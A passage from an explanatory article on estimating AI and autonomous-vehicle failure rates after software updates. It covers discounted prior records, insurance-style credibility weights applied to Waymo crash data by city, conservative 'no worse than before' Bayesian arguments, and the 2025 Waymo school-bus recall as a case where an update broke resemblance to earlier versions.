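| 4 | 0.04 | 0.15 million | 0.16 million |

The last column follows from the formula because wE₀ cannot exceed 1 / (2D). If the update lowered the rate by only 20%, even a billion old tasks would be worth no more than 2.2 million new ones.

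These values are rough because the general formula assumes large samples in which the new data far outnumber the borrowed data. They don't need to be precise, since doubling the best weight lowers predictive accuracy by only about 0.15 nats. But using full weight when the true rate has fallen from 10 to 4 lowers accuracy by about 11 nats, and Reznik warns that using a large, incompatible record at full weight is far worse than using no old record.

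Under the formula, it is also better to discount the whole record than to keep only a recent part at full weight, because the longer record gives a more precise estimate of the old rate. This assumes the old rate was steady. If it was already drifting, the last few weeks of the record may be more relevant than the first.

The company needs D to choose the weight, but D depends on the new rate it is trying to estimate. Some methods learn the weight from the data instead. But Shen, Carvalho and colleagues proved in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) that, for a wide class of models, the learned weight shrinks to zero if the two datasets differ at all and doesn't settle at one even if they agree perfectly. Reznik considers the shrinking correct, since a tiny share of an enormous record can still be worth a useful number of tasks. But when the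 datasets agree, a weight below one wastes evidence. A company with a long history of updates can instead look at how much past updates changed the rate.

### Credibility weights across cities and versions

Insurers have long done something similar. To price a policy for a town with few claims, they blend the town's own claim rate with the average for all towns:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate

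Z is the *credibility weight*, the share of the estimate that comes from the town's own experience. In the standard version, Z = E / (E + K), where E is the town's exposure and K is the variance within towns divided by the variance between them. Z is high if the town has a lot of data or if towns really differ from each other.

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026. The cars drove an estimated 116 million miles, so the overall rate was 5.59 crashes per million miles.

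| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate per million | Credibility weight | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

K, the mileage at which a city's own record would count for half of its estimate, is about 56 million miles here. Austin's rate falls the most, from 10.15 to 6.12 crashes per million miles, well below Garwood's interval of 8.0 to 12.7 for its 74 crashes. Austin's record gets so little weight because Jang estimated the variance within cities from separate software versions and quarters, whose rates vary far more than Poisson chance would produce. With Poisson variation alone, the usual formula would give Austin a weight of about 0.9 and a rate of 9.7. An insurer has to decide whether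 Austin's high rate will last, and can't determine that from 74 crashes.

The full model is a hierarchical Poisson model, in which the logarithm of the crash rate is a sum:

log rate = baseline + driving conditions + city effect + version effect + city-and-version effect

The last three effects come from distributions centred on zero, whose spread is estimated from the data. If cities are alike, each estimate moves closer to the average. In an extension, each city's estimate relies more on data from cities with similar streets, population and crash history than on data from the rest, using a similarity measure learned by a neural network.

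Jang tested learned similarity by hiding each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. A single rate for all cities did very badly, with a total log-likelihood of −133. The model with independent city effects scored −28 and the one with learned similarity scored −30, so learned similarity brought no visible benefit. In simulations where the learned similarity was correct by design, it took about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of showing an advantage over a simpler similarity measure, so four cities are too few to show whether it works.

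The evidence on versions is weaker still, because a single version label covers about 99% of the crashes. The fitted effects imply that this version crashes about 14 times as often per mile as the one before it. Jang used Waymo's mileage by city, not by version, so the difference may come from the mileage figures rather than the software. The forecasts for new cities also look far too low. The median forecast for Boston is 1.2 crashes per million miles, less than half the rate in any of the four existing cities. The forecasts appear to leave out the effect of the version that nearly all the cars run, and including it would multiply them by about six.

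### "No worse than before"

Credibility weights are useful only when there have been incidents. If neither the old version nor the new one has had a serious incident, an assessor has only their clean records and some reasons to think the change did no harm. Regulators in other fields accept such reasons. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

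Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, express this belief as a probability c that the new system fails no more often than the old one. They found that reusing the old system's probability distribution as the prior for the new one can be optimistic, even when the assessor is *certain* that the new system is no worse.

Even if an update can only improve a system, an assessor should sometimes be less confident after a failure-free test than if the update had changed nothing. Suppose the old system was equally likely to fail once in 10,000 uses or once in 100. An assessor who applies that prior to the new system and sees 1,000 uses without a failure will practically rule out the higher rate and expect a failure about once in 10,000 uses. But the update may have made a bad system ten times better and left a good one unchanged.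 The new system then fails either once in 10,000 uses or once in 1,000, and 1,000 uses without a failure aren't enough to rule out the higher rate. The expected failure rate after the test is then about once in 2,800 uses.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues extend this approach to a change of conditions, using the conservative Bayesian method from earlier, which looks for the worst prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. In their example, a self-driving car with unchanged software moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor starts with three beliefs:

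- There is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- The same is true of summer scenarios.
- There is a 90% chance that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter. This belief rests on adverse scenarios making up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the paper gives a confidence of 0.844 in that claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old winter conditions raises the confidence to about 0.899. The paper equates this to adding about 120 summer scenarios, so each winter scenario counts roughly an eighth as much as a summer one.

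More winter driving adds less and less, because of the remaining 10% doubt. A clean winter record is evidence against the possibility that the car is bad in both seasons. It is no evidence against the possibility that the car is good in winter and bad in summer. The following hypothetical prior satisfies all three beliefs:

| Failures in winter | Failures in summer | Probability before driving | Probability after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios |
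|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 81% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 5% |
| None | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 11% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 4% |

The third row has become slightly more probable, and only summer driving can reduce it.

This prior gives a confidence in the claim of about 0.85, the sum of the first two rows, which is below the 0.899 that the paper reports as the lowest value the three beliefs allow. The paper omits the proof of its theorem, so its numbers are best treated as illustrations until someone explains the difference. It also leaves changes to the software itself to future work, and those are the changes AI developers make most often.

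The 90% also needs justification. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an added safety check could justify strong confidence. They say only that bug fixes are more likely to help than to make things worse, so a cautious assessor could use 50% for those. They cite the Ariane 5 rocket as a warning, because its inertial platform was reused from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that the new conditions were no more demanding.

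### What the old record has to contain

An assessor can reuse part of a record only if the record shows which part is relevant. Suppose that 30 of the company's 40 old incidents came from a file-search tool that the update replaced. The company could set those 30 aside and give the other ten a high weight. If the record contains only dates and the word "incident", the company has to choose one weight for all 40.

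Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that missing detail can also make a cautious analysis too optimistic. They consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Whether the log records the type of failure makes no difference until the monitor fails, but it can matter greatly afterwards. In their example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account may then need about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of further correct decisions is enough to regain that confidence.

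A good monitor might almost never make one particular kind of error. If the assessor can't rule this out, a single error of that kind is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred will miss this evidence. These are worst-case results with illustrative targets, but they support recording the type of failure, the software version and the conditions for every decision where practical. Salako and Muhammad add that their results apply only between significant updates or changes of environment.

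### When an update breaks the resemblance

All these methods work best when successive versions resemble one another, but sometimes an update changes behaviour substantially. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a Waymo release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the update, some cars stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, because the software had calculated that they were blocking the bus. Earlier releases also had features to keep the cars from blocking buses, but this behaviour appeared only with the new one. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between late September and mid-November, and no collisions.

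Millions of earlier miles could not have revealed this fault, and a crash record would have missed it even afterwards because nobody crashed. The faulty release also falls within the period of Jang's data, where one label covers nearly all the crashes before, during and after it. A model that uses that label as its version effect therefore can't distinguish the faulty release from the releases around it.

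The fix raised the same problem again. Waymo finished installing it in November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after that, and that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. At least one later case had a different immediate cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a car that stopped for a bus in January and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no. An assessor who expected the fixed cars to be no worse than the cars before August would have had to consider the assistants as well as the software.

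The methods differ in how quickly they recover from such a break. Suppose the company's old version had 48 incidents in 12 million tasks, or 4 per million, and an update raises the true rate to 20. If the counts match their expected values, the estimates are:

| Method | Estimate after 1 month | Estimate after 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Old record at full weight | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Old record at weight 0.3 | 7.5 | 11.3 |
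| Hierarchical model that expects versions to differ by about 30% | 10 | 15 |
| No old record | 20 | 20 |

The hierarchical model recovers faster than the two fixed weights here because its prior carries less weight than even the discounted record. If past updates had changed the rate very little, the prior would favor smaller differences and the model would recover more slowly. In practice, 20 incidents in a month when 4 were expected would set off an alarm, and the company would stop using the old record.

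There is no such warning when incidents are rare. Suppose the old version had no serious incidents in 12 million tasks, and an update creates a true rate of 1 per million. The first month, with 1 million tasks, has a 37% chance of passing without a serious incident. If it does, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.23 per million with the old record at full weight, 0.65 with a weight of 0.3, and 3 without the old record. The first two limits are below the true rate.

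The "no worse" method has the same weakness if the assessor's confidence is misplaced. A car that fails in 1 of every 500 summer scenarios has a 67% chance of completing 200 of them without a failure. If it did, the assessor in the published example would be about 90% confident that the car fails no more than once in 1,000. A company that relies on an old record for a claim about rare harm should therefore also publish the limit it gets from the new version's record alone.
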